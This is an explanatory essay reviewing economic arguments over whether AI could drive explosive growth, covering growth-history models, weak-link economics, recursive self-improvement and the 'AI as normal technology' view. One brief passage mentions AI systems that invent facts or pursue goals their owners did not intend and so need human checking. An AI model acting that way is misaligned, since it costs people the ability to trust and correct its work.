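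The usual explanation is that people began to have fewer children as they grew richer. Extra output used to feed more people, who had more ideas, but now it mostly makes the same people better off. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that this explains how growth in world output could speed up enormously over 10,000 years even though income per person in the richest countries has grown at a constant rate for 150 years. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* adds that when new ideas get harder to find, even steady growth needs ever more people looking for them.

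If that explanation is right, the old trend will resume only if something else starts turning output into new ideas at an increasing rate. AI that does research is the obvious candidate, but we can't tell from a curve fitted to the centuries before 1960 whether such AI is coming.

### How good are the ancient figures?

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel challenges the earliest data behind the accelerating growth curve. He reports that Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

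The early population figures are few and round. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) takes its population levels from Kremer, and its data file gives 7 million people in 4000 BCE, 14 million in 3000, 27 million in 2000 and 50 million in 1000. Population almost exactly doubles each millennium, which looks more like a rule of thumb than a set of measurements. Even if the figures are taken at face value, growth doesn't accelerate consistently. Population more than triples in the last millennium BCE, then grows by only 56% in the next thousand years.

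Garfinkel fitted an equation like Roodman's to the population figures up to 1700. His estimate of B ranged from about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero, so the figures can't rule out steady growth before industry. He also showed that a positive B for the whole record needn't mean a long acceleration. Fitting the equation to a history with no growth until 1700 and steady 2% growth afterwards would also give a B clearly above zero, although the growth rate changed only once. He thinks a single jump around the industrial revolution explains the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration.

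He also has other reasons from economic history to favour a jump. Industry started in Britain, even though China had about 30 times as many people and would have been the likelier place if more people meant more ideas. Farming economies also grew differently from industrial ones. They grew mostly by clearing land, spreading new crops and trading more widely, and they got nearly all their energy from plants and muscles.

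In the discussion below the post, Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, as Kremer claimed, when the important question is whether B is above zero. Any positive value makes growth accelerate and, if nothing intervenes, explode. That is correct, but the size of B matters to people alive now because it determines how soon the explosion would come. Starting from 3% growth, it would take 61 years if B is 0.55 and 333 years if B is 0.1.

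Roodman also said that when a curve misses several points in a row in the same direction, it is a sign that the curve has the wrong shape. His own curve does this. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher each time than in at least 90% of his simulations, and it was unexpectedly low at all four dates he tested since 1990. He accepts that the 19th century was probably a break from what came before.

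Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, objected to Hanson's growth modes. He pointed out that a series of separate modes has many more adjustable numbers than a single curve, so it should fit the data better even if it is wrong. He added that the growth rate rose continuously after 1500, the only period with tolerable data, which doesn't look much like two steady rates with a jump between them.

Archaeologists are slowly producing better evidence, though it has a similar problem. *A Bayesian approach to technological emergence, climate variability, and demographic stability* (2026) estimates that the population of northern South America grew by only about 0.8% per century for over 9,000 years. Around 3,600 years ago, growth rose to about 11% per century, roughly 13 times as fast. That resembles a jump between two modes, but the researchers used a model with exactly two growth rates and one turning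 point, so a gradual acceleration would also have appeared as a jump. The estimate also covers only one region, so it can't establish what happened worldwide.

The dispute over shape matters less for the future than one might expect. Garfinkel reasons that if growth has jumped twice, a simple estimate should give better than even odds that it will jump at least once more, though the estimate gives no date. Roodman finds the jumps plausible and puts significant weight on the possibility that they are all in the past. *How does David Roodman's world GDP model translate to TAI timelines?* recommends against using the model to predict when transformative AI will arrive, but describes it as a good reply to people who call such a change unprecedented. The record seems to make another acceleration reasonable to consider, but it is far too thin to predict when one would come.

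### Today's growth can't last either

Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On* uses simple arithmetic to show that growth of 2 or 3% a year can't continue indefinitely, even though it has lasted for as long as anyone remembers. After 8,200 years of 2% growth, an economy would be 1.02^8,200 times as large, or about 3 × 10^70. The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could leave it in that time without travelling much faster than light. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies the size of today's.

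Some readers replied that people can create more value without using more material, by writing better novels or designing better software. Karnofsky addresses this in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. Economic value isn't made of atoms, so the calculation isn't a strict physical proof. But for the objection to hold, every atom in the galaxy would have to yield more value than the whole world now produces, which is hard to take seriously. Even *This Can Go On*, written as a reply to Karnofsky, agrees that 2% annual growth for 8,200 years looks unfeasible. Energy would limit growth much sooner. Do the Math calculates that if energy use grew by 2.3% a year, people would need the sun's entire output in about 1,350 years.

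Today's growth rate must therefore end, but the arithmetic doesn't determine how. Karnofsky describes three possible endings: growth fades away, a catastrophe destroys the economy, or growth speeds up until it hits the limits much earlier. An economy that doubled every year would reach them within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month would take 20 years. The calculation doesn't make any of these endings more likely in this century than in the year 4000. Five more centuries of 2% annual growth would make the economy about 20,000 times larger, still far below the limits.

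### The "most important century"

Karnofsky uses the limit as one step in a larger argument, which he summarises in Cold Takes' *The "most important century" blog post series*. He argues that sufficiently advanced technology could let a civilisation spread through the galaxy and last for a very long time, as a utopia, a dystopia or something in between. He thinks this could happen much sooner than the thousands of years that most people who accept the idea assume, if AI automated scientific research. More output would then again produce more ideas, with AI systems taking the place of extra people. Based on comparisons between AI models and the human brain, and on a survey of AI researchers, he judged that such AI would more likely than not arrive this century. If it does, people alive now might influence the lives of an enormous number of future people.

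Karnofsky argues that our century is already extraordinary, in reply to the objection that calling it the decisive one sounds too extraordinary to be true. If growth at today's rate can last at most 82 more centuries, this century will be among the 80 or so fastest-growing there will ever be, even if nothing unusual happens with AI.

This is a fair answer to someone who rejects the conclusion only because it sounds wild. It does not justify the step from one of the top 80 to the top. That step depends on the claims about AI, and the growth record supports only part of them. The record shows that growth has sped up before, and it fits the theory that more minds produce more ideas, but it contains no evidence about whether AI can do research or when it will.

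In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky writes that if history turned out to be a series of separate growth modes rather than a smooth curve, his conclusions would still look about right, though his arguments would be somewhat weaker. This is because his main reason for expecting explosive growth comes from economic theory, which predicts it if machines take over both research and the production of goods.

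## How could AI bring about a change of that size?

The theory starts from the fact that, in every economy so far, firms could use a year's profits to buy more machines but not to quickly add more workers, who take about 20 years to raise. Machines therefore accumulate faster than workers, and each extra machine adds less, as a tenth lathe adds little to a workshop with four machinists. If AI systems could do the machinists' work, a firm could buy more labor as well as more machines.

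### Workers that money can buy

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed the case for explosive growth, which they define as world output rising at least 30% above its previous peak within a year. That is about ten times the usual growth rate.

The first reason AI could bring about such a large change is that it can be copied. A developer has to train an AI system only once and can then run as many copies as its computers will hold, whereas each human lawyer takes years to train.

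The copies then produce output that pays for more copies. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated how cheap an AI worker would have to be for this loop alone to bring explosive growth, without any new inventions. In their model, an AI worker matches the average American worker, and the condition is

cost of one AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that people save and invest. If they invest 20%, which is normal for a Western country, an AI worker can cost at most $15,000. That is also roughly what Erdil and Besiroglu think one would cost. They assume that a human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 calculations a second, and price that much computing at 2023 rates.

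The match is much less impressive than it looks, because the brain figure could easily be ten times too low. If so, an AI worker would cost $150,000, and people would have to invest everything they produced. Hardware prices have been halving about every two and a half years, and at that pace the cost would fall back to the original estimate in a little over eight years. But the calculation leaves out robots. Welding robots cost about $100,000 each, so an AI worker that needs a body would cost far more than the target at today's saving rates. The calculation also assumes that someone has written software as efficient as the brain.

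Research strengthens the loop. Suppose output depends on the stock of ideas, A, and on K, which covers everything people can buy more of, now including AI workers:

output = A × K^b

If b is 1, doubling all the machines and AI workers doubles output, much as a second identical factory would. New ideas then raise output further, and part of the extra output pays for more AI researchers. Ideas get harder to find, and the estimate Erdil and Besiroglu use implies that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by only about a quarter. Growth still keeps speeding up in their model as long as b is above 0.68. This is the hyperbolic growth that Kremer and Roodman described.

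Physical limits would eventually stop this growth, though perhaps not soon. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and that towns and cities cover about 1.5% of habitable land. They conclude that output could grow at least a hundredfold before land or energy ran out. At 30% a year, that would take less than 20 years.

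Erdil and Besiroglu take more seriously the worry that extra AI workers might only make more of the same. More people would both give and need more haircuts, but doubling the number of AI workers would double the supply of haircuts without adding any customers. Growth would then depend on giving each person better or more varied things. Erdil and Besiroglu think there is plenty of room for this, since most people live far below the standard of the richest residents of their own country, but they accept that explosive growth would be much harder to reach if AI couldn't speed up research.

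They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. Davidson's 2021 report gave explosive growth only a 30% chance, even if somebody builds sufficiently advanced AI. Both figures are judgements. The models show that such growth is possible if AI can replace workers in nearly everything, and most of the disagreement is about how much work "nearly everything" has to cover.

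### Weak links

The main objection comes from Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) observes that computers can invert matrices almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. He calls tasks like choosing the matrix "weak links" because they limit total output however much the other tasks improve.

Jones doesn't doubt that AI will keep improving. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), he opens the published version of his article by calling AI probably "the most transformative technology of the modern era". But he expects economic growth to rise only modestly in the medium term.

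How much a weak link matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which Hanson also used to join his growth modes. Here it measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Suppose cooking and serving each account for half of a restaurant's costs. Let x be the amount of cooking and y the amount of serving, both starting at 1. A machine then makes cooking free and unlimited, and the cooks retrain as waiters, so y rises to 2.

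If the elasticity is zero, every meal needs a fixed amount of each task, and output is the smaller of x and y. The restaurant can serve at most twice as many meals, because it has run out of waiters.

If the elasticity is 0.5, diners will accept somewhat better food in place of some of the service. The formula becomes

1/output = ½ × (1/x) + ½ × (1/y)

If cooking is unlimited, the first term is zero. The second term is ½ × ½, or ¼, so output is 4. If the elasticity is 1, output is the square root of x × y, which grows without limit as x grows.

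The cooks' retraining matters as much as the machine. The table shows how much output increases, with and without retraining, in an economy where tasks that make up half of all costs become free.

| Elasticity of substitution | If workers stay in their old jobs | If everyone moves to the remaining tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | no gain | 2 times |
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times |
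| 0.75 | 8 times | 16 times |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

Economists who seem to disagree about AI are sometimes making different assumptions about whether workers move to the tasks that AI can't do. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that they all do. With nine tenths of tasks automated and an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, they find that output rises a hundredfold. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, hold the amount of work done on other tasks fixed. They estimate that if AI did all the cognitive work that now earns a third of national income, at no cost, output would rise by less than 20% with an elasticity of 0.3. Software accounts for about 2% of the American economy, and making it free would raise output by less than 1%.

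Moving takes time, so the smaller figures are probably a better guide to the first few years and the larger ones to what comes later. Even then, the rise happens only once. A hundredfold increase spread over 80 years is about 6% growth a year, which would be remarkable but far from explosive.

### What is the elasticity?

Nobody has directly measured how easily one task can substitute for another. Economists have mostly estimated how easily machines as a whole replace workers as a whole. Erdil and Besiroglu rely on a review that gives a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87. Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3, the average in a different review, and argue that the figure for tasks must be lower still, because firms hand whole tasks over to machines when wages rise, which makes machines and workers look easier to swap than tasks are.

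Jones and Tonetti's most persuasive evidence comes from computers. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other tasks, businesses should be spending a growing share of their income on it. The share of American business income that goes to computers rose to about 4.3% during the dot-com boom but has since fallen to 3.0%. As computing became more abundant, the value of each additional unit fell enough to reduce its share of income, which is what we would expect if weak links limit output.

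That is good evidence about computers as people have used them so far, but it may not apply to AI. A faster chip mostly does the same tasks faster, while the claim about AI is that it will take over tasks that machines have never been able to do. The elasticity might also change when half of all tasks are nearly free, which has never happened in any economy.

The weak-links dispute probably explains more of the disagreement among experts than differences over how fast AI will improve. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that expert forecasts differed mainly because experts had different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) gives the same explanation for the gap between economists and people in the AI industry.

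### Does any task stay human?

If the elasticity is below 1, long-run growth depends on the last few tasks. Jones and Tonetti consider an economy in which machines eventually do 95% of tasks at no cost and people permanently do the rest, which might include running a kindergarten class or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Output ends up several times higher, but growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti guess that this is 0.5% a year, so growth would end up well below today's rate. If machines can do every task, this limit disappears and growth explodes.

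They also simulated the path between now and then. In one version, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in American business since 1950. Growth speeds up because automation produces ideas and ideas produce more automation, but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been if growth had stayed steady. Whether machines will eventually do every task makes no visible difference for the next 75 years.

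In the other version, the whole economy improves as fast as the computer industry has. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential task always needs a person.

The slow version is less certain than its smooth curves suggest. Jones and Tonetti calculate how strongly growth feeds on itself in the middle case, where the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it. If the result is above 1, growth eventually explodes. It is 2.06 for the computer version and 0.95 for the ordinary version, so correcting a small error could put even the ordinary version above 1, though the explosion would then be a long way off. Errors are likely because Jones and Tonetti estimated the share of tasks automated in each period by asking ChatGPT's research tool, a step they call heroic. They also describe their numbers as preliminary.

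Erdil and Besiroglu draw a different conclusion from the same mathematics. If machines take over a constant 1% of tasks each year, growth is slow at first and extremely fast at the end, when the last weak links are automated. Decades of modest growth would therefore be weak evidence against explosive growth later. The point is fair, but it makes the forecast as hard to test as Open Philanthropy's.

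People may keep doing a task because machines can't do it, or because they don't trust machines to do it. Erdil and Besiroglu discuss AI systems that need a person to check them because they invent facts or pursue goals their owners didn't intend. A task that needs constant checking limits growth much as an unautomated task does. They think the need for checking would quite plausibly prevent explosive growth if it affected a quarter of all tasks and the elasticity were about a third, though they consider both figures pessimistic.

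Weak links don't slow the dangers of AI the way they slow growth. Jones points out that breaking one link can be enough to break a chain. An AI system that was superhuman only at software could help someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory, long before AI had done much for growth.

### AI that does AI research

Automating AI research might speed up the automation of all other tasks. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". But an explosion does not necessarily follow. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress could slow down even if machines did all the research.

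*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out how strong the loop would have to be for AI progress to keep speeding up even if companies stopped adding researchers and computers. The paper calls this a "self-sustaining acceleration". Its lead author, Tom Cunningham, is one of the organisers of the July statement.

Their loop has three parts. More capable AI makes research more productive. Research produces more efficient algorithms, so developers need less computing to reach the same result. More efficient algorithms then make the next AI system more capable. Progress sustains itself if

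(efficiency gained from research) × (research gained from capability) × (capability gained from efficiency) > 1

Cunningham and colleagues put the first term at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the people and computers used for research. For the last term, they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. A gain of about 15% in efficiency adds one point to the index. So the loop sustains itself only if one extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive, which is enough to produce the efficiency gain for the next point.

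Nobody knows the middle term, which is how much each point raises productivity. Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate from Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI saved engineers any time. Anthropic staff have since said that Claude makes them about four times as productive. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, each point added about 9%. At that rate, each point leads to a little under 0.6 of another point, and the loop dies away unless people keep adding researchers and computers. To reach the threshold where the loop sustains itself, productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold over the same period.

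Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough", though it seems to be getting stronger. They think the fourfold figure is too high, which would put the true rate further below the threshold. But the 9% figure is an average over more than a year, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did.

The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times. If research inputs had only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the loop would already be self-sustaining. But companies have recently been putting much more computing into AI that writes code, and if research inputs have more than tripled, the threshold is higher. The calculation is more useful for showing which numbers matter than for ruling out an acceleration.

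### What the companies' own figures measure

Much of the evidence that AI speeds up AI research comes from the companies that sell AI. Cunningham and colleagues collected figures on this speedup from Anthropic, OpenAI and METR.

| Finding | How it was measured | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's researchers and engineers are about 4 times as productive with Claude | A staff survey, published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 | People judged their own speed |
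| Anthropic's engineers each add about 8 times as much code a day as in 2024 | Lines of code, up to the second quarter of 2026 | More code isn't necessarily better code |
| Claude Mythos Preview beat people at AI research decisions 64% of the time, against 50% for Claude models from 2025 | Anthropic's comparison of the model's decisions with those of human researchers | Anthropic was assessing its own product |
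| At OpenAI, the share of research computing that goes to AI coding grew 100-fold in six months | OpenAI's internal records, reported in July 2026 | It shows how much researchers use AI, and says nothing about results |
| Technical workers are 1.4 to 2 times as productive with AI | A METR survey from early 2026 | People judged their own speed |

The surveys deserve the least weight. METR's workers and Anthropic's staff gave very different answers to similar questions, and an earlier METR study found that AI had slowed experienced programmers down. The growth in AI coding at OpenAI is harder to dismiss, because computing is expensive and researchers had other uses for it. But if the share started out tiny, it could still be small after a 100-fold rise, and OpenAI hasn't published the figure.

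In tests, models working alone have done well on some problems and badly on others. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview did better on optimisation problems, such as making a program run faster, than human researchers who had 40 hours for the same problem. On problems of this kind, the model can quickly check whether a change has helped. The newest models still failed most of the time on complicated debugging problems.

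METR's best-known measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It combines results from different tests into a single trend, but that trend has passed what the tests can reliably measure. METR said in May 2026 that its current tasks were unreliable for measuring horizons above 16 hours. A long horizon also doesn't mean that a model can work unsupervised for that long, since it fails half of the tasks at that length.

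Forecasters disagree about where this leads. In August 2025, METR asked how likely it was that the growth rate of effective computing, which combines hardware and better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median expert said 20%, and the median superforecaster, a forecaster with an unusually good record, said 8%. In May 2026, Clark put the chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60%. Clark's forecast and the lower ones could both be reasonable, because an AI that could build its successor might do so no faster than people would.

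### Weak links inside AI research

The argument about weak links also applies within AI research. Suppose training a model involves two procedures, each of which takes half the computing. If AI eliminated the computing needed for one, the total would fall by half, and further work on that procedure wouldn't reduce it any more. Some procedures also have a limit on how much they can improve. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, its speed can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect bursts of fast progress that stall when they reach a part of the work that AI can't improve.

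Computing power is the resource most likely to run short. Researchers have to test their ideas, and in 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments and other work that didn't feed directly into a released model. A million AI researchers with a fixed number of chips would spend much of their time waiting to run experiments. Better algorithms also seem to help most when developers train very large models, so if computing power stopped growing, new algorithms might soon add little. But developers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they were building large models, and they might find ones that suit smaller models if chips were scarce.

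Money can loosen this limit, because more capable models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, although investors still fund most of the companies' spending. This loop is slower than the software-only loop because building a data centre takes longer than copying a program.

Even a real acceleration might not spread to the rest of the economy. AI improves most easily at tasks with quick, clear feedback, such as coding, much of mathematics and parts of AI research. Cunningham and colleagues think progress on these tasks is likely to speed up before progress on broader abilities. AI could produce many new mathematical proofs while hospitals and building sites change slowly. But they add that a system good at narrow problems might discover how to make AI learn from very few examples, which would help it with broader ones.

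### Taking decisions in people's place

The claim that AI would take over decisions from people could hold even if growth barely changed.

*Closer to Language than Steam* (Fang, Tao and Li, 2025) compares AI with writing and printing instead of with engines. Writing let people store their thoughts outside their heads, printing let them copy those thoughts cheaply, and AI can also produce new ones. The comparison explains why someone might think AI will bring a bigger change than the steam engine did, but it is only an analogy, and the formulas the paper builds on it contain no measurements.

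Second Thoughts claims that AI may become the first technology "more adaptable than we are". In the past, when a machine took over a job, people moved to work that machines couldn't do. If AI could learn the new work faster than people, moving would no longer help. One reader replied that AI doesn't yet adapt like this. An older model had turned his father's handwritten documents into gibberish, and better instructions wouldn't have fixed it. The family had to wait for a newer model, which could read them.

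Machines that make decisions aren't new either. A thermostat decides when to turn on the heating, and trading programs decide what to buy faster than a person can read the price. In both cases, people chose the goal and a narrow set of options in advance. The stronger claim about AI is that it would also choose what to work on and what counts as a good result. Anthropic's comparison of research decisions is an early test of part of that claim, in one field and with people still setting the overall aim.

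This argument is related to the economic one. Jones's example of a weak link is a person deciding which hypothesis to test, and Erdil and Besiroglu note that growth could stay slow if people insisted on keeping the important decisions. In these models, explosive growth requires people to hand over to AI nearly all the decisions that production and research depend on. A society that kept some of those decisions would probably grow more slowly. The models don't address whether its citizens could make that choice, which is a political question.

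## Why do some researchers expect AI to be an ordinary technology?

Jones expects modest growth because the tasks machines can't do will limit the gains from automating the rest. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, expect slow change mainly because people take decades to reorganise their work around a new technology, however capable it is. They set out this view in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, and have since defended and revised it in their newsletter of the same name.

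In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they don't mean minor. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to AI researchers, Narayanan (2026) went further and put AI "on the scale of the industrial revolution". He and Kapoor therefore disagree with believers in transformative AI more about the speed of the change and whether people will stay in control than about its size. They see AI as a tool that people can and should control, and they expect its economic effects to take decades. They call this the median outcome and give no probabilities.

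### Four stages, each with its own delays

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between better AI methods, the products that companies build with them, and the way people use those products. Narayanan's talk divides use into two stages.

| Stage | Example from software | What slows it down |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Methods | Language models that write better code | Computing costs; researchers crowding around the same popular ideas |
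| Products | Coding agents | Errors that are costly in real use; knowledge that nobody has written down |
| Early adoption | Programmers moving from casual experiments to more careful ways of using agents | Habits, and the time people need to learn the benefits and risks |
| Adaptation | Perhaps software tailored to each team and written in-house | Reorganising firms, retraining staff, changing laws |

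Narayanan thinks the last stage takes decades and had not really begun by July 2026, even in software.

The step from method to product can be slow when mistakes are dangerous. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned to beat any human at chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because developers couldn't let unsafe cars learn on public roads. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra identifies two delays in this argument: developers have to wait for data from real use, and people may not want to be test subjects.

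Inadequate testing can let a faulty AI tool into hospitals. The software company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. Kapoor and Narayanan explain that the tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the disease.

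AI agents have a related problem. An agent that completes 70% of its tasks may always succeed at the same 70%, so a firm can safely give it those. Or it may fail unpredictably at any task three times in ten, which makes it nearly useless without supervision. Narayanan says none of the agent tests his team examined distinguished between these cases. The team therefore measured reliability separately, including how consistent an agent is, how well it copes with small changes and whether it can tell when it has failed. Over about two years of new models, accuracy rose sharply, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. This helps explain why firms might hesitate to use very capable systems, though stronger models have come out since.

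### Why electricity took forty years

The main precedent comes from Paul David's study of how American factories adopted electricity. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which drove all the machines through gears and belts. When electricity arrived, owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor, left everything else as it was, and gained little.

Electricity helped factories most by letting owners send power wherever they needed it, so they could arrange machines along a production line. But that required redesigning the building, giving workers more autonomy, and changing how they were hired and trained. Nobody knew how to do this until many firms had experimented. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics".

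Narayanan compares the hoped-for use of AI agents as "drop-in replacements" for workers to the first use of electricity in factories. If the comparison holds, firms will gain little from replacing employees with agents and much more from reorganising their work, which will take a generation.

Electricity is only one case. Unlike a dynamo, AI could help firms redesign their own work, and new firms could organise themselves around it from the start, which might speed up adoption. But change can be slow for reasons other than a lack of good advice. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) gives the example of air traffic control, which still depends on technology from the middle of the 20th century even though the drawbacks of not modernising are plain. Reform there requires many organisations to agree, and advice from AI might not speed that up much.

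Small gains from AI today don't mean it will never matter much. Twenty years after Edison's station opened, electricity had also produced only small gains in measured productivity, and its larger effects came later.

### How much people use AI

AI has gained users quickly, but people use it for only a small share of their working hours. According to a survey that Kapoor and Narayanan discuss, 40% of American adults used generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, in August 2024, two years after the first mass-market product came out. Personal computers took three years to reach 20%, but they were expensive, while a chatbot can be free. Most people used AI only occasionally, so it accounted for just 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

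The survey's authors estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Both ends of that range follow from the same sum:

share of working hours × 25% = gain in productivity

The estimate assumes that an hour of work with AI produces 25% more than an hour without it. Even people who used AI in every working hour would therefore produce only 25% more, and the increase would happen once. To change the economy as much as industrialisation did, AI would have to add far more to each hour or do much of the work without people. The survey is more than two years old, so it is a poor guide to what today's coding agents add. It is better evidence that the number of users is a weak measure of how much an economy has changed.

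Other figures support the same point. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but a year later it apparently had only 200 million. The American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, though often for chores such as transcribing dictated notes. The share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to about 12% in 2024.

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples also suggests that adoption can be fast. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose them on any given day. Then GPT-5, released in 2025, began to switch to such a model automatically, and use rose dramatically. This didn't take a generation, because people no longer had to choose the model themselves. A better product can end some delays this quickly, but others, such as the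 time it takes to reorganise a hospital, are probably closer to the delays in electrification.

More recent observers still see nothing unusual in how people adopt AI. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, a talk to historians in November 2026, said people were taking it up in "the most normal way imaginable" (How to Think About Technology, 2026). That is a fair description of how people use a chatbot, but we can't infer from it whether firms will eventually need fewer workers.

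### Jobs so far

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts the economic half of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). By their account of his case, economic growth had been average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed easy to automate. These figures rule out a general collapse in employment by May 2026, but they don't show whether one will come later. National totals can also hide losses among particular groups, such as people looking for a first job.

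Software engineering is a better early test, because engineers adopted AI agents sooner than most people. Narayanan divides the job into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering a product that someone is accountable for. AI has mostly sped up the writing and debugging, which he says was only about a third of the work. If that part took no time, a team could finish at most one and a half times as many projects. Narayanan thinks the other two parts are growing, since more code means more to plan and check. He and Kapoor also looked at companies that blamed layoffs on AI, and found that all of them were under financial pressure.

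He gives examples of jobs that survived automation. About ten years ago the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would be practically extinct within five years, but there are now more of them, and they use AI enthusiastically. When a scan becomes cheaper to read, doctors order more scans. Cash machines made it cheaper to run a bank branch, so banks opened more branches and hired more tellers.

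The evidence on translators is less clear. Narayanan said in July 2026 that translators' employment had remained more or less stable, although AI had nearly matched their skill almost a decade earlier. But the 2025 essay lists translators, along with copywriters, among the few occupations with substantial job losses. The two statements may rest on different data or count different people. Until someone reconciles them, translators are weak evidence for either side.

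Extra demand protects jobs only while people are needed to meet it. Banks with more branches needed tellers because the machines couldn't do everything a teller did. If an AI system could do a radiologist's whole job, more scans would not require more radiologists. The past examples are reassuring about systems that do part of a job, which is what most AI has done so far.

### What would prove them wrong?

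Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if the technology keeps improving quickly. They therefore don't think a new model with astonishing test scores would prove them wrong, or that a disappointing one would prove them right. When GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, interest in their essay surged, and they replied that these readers had missed the point.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that the easier a task is to score, the less it resembles the work that matters most in a profession, which makes most of the usual evidence irrelevant to their argument. For example, GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but lawyers spend much of their time on work that has no single correct answer, such as preparing a court filing.

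Narayanan and Kapoor raise the same objection to some forecasts. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 95% chance that AI would reach "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, but the question defined parity by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, so the forecast could come true without any mathematician losing a job. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo published a description of the world up to 2026. They call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but those about its effects on society were mostly wrong, as Kokotajlo accepted. People who underestimate how fast AI will improve may therefore still be right about how slowly society will change, and the other way round.

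Narayanan and Kapoor make some predictions that could fail. They expect AI to spread slowly wherever mistakes are serious, as in medicine. If hospitals or courts handed most of their important decisions to modern AI within a few years, that prediction would be wrong. They also predict that AI will not do much better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting political events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. An AI that won debates against experts would challenge the prediction about persuasion but wouldn't refute it, because winning a debate is different from getting someone to act against their own interests.

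Scott Alexander, who worked with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years, doubts that people are anywhere near the limit. He argues that evolution didn't select our ancestors for forecasting elections, so there is no reason to think the human brain does it as well as possible. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that human ability depends far more on tools and training than on biology, and that better AI will improve human forecasters too. Their reply is reasonable, but it makes their prediction harder to test, because a person who does little except pass on an AI's answer would count as a human forecaster with a good tool.

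Their critics have also asked them what the world will look like in 2027. They answer "Pretty much like the world in 2025" and decline to describe 2035 or 2045. They also say many readers may find their central claim almost tautological. Because their theory predicts little change for decades, it can't be proved wrong soon.

### What if AI improves itself?

Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their emphasis most on recursive self-improvement. In September 2025, they wrote that AI researchers were nowhere close to it. They had barely discussed it in the essay because they thought a better design couldn't remove obstacles outside the laboratory. But in a footnote to the guide, they admitted their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if somebody achieved self-improvement.

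By July 2026, Narayanan was stating the exception as part of the main claim rather than in a footnote. He said the framework holds "unless and until" there is some break with the past, for example through self-improvement. He also said companies could achieve self-improvement in the laboratory, though the term might mean anything from automated trial and error to replacing the worldwide community of AI researchers.

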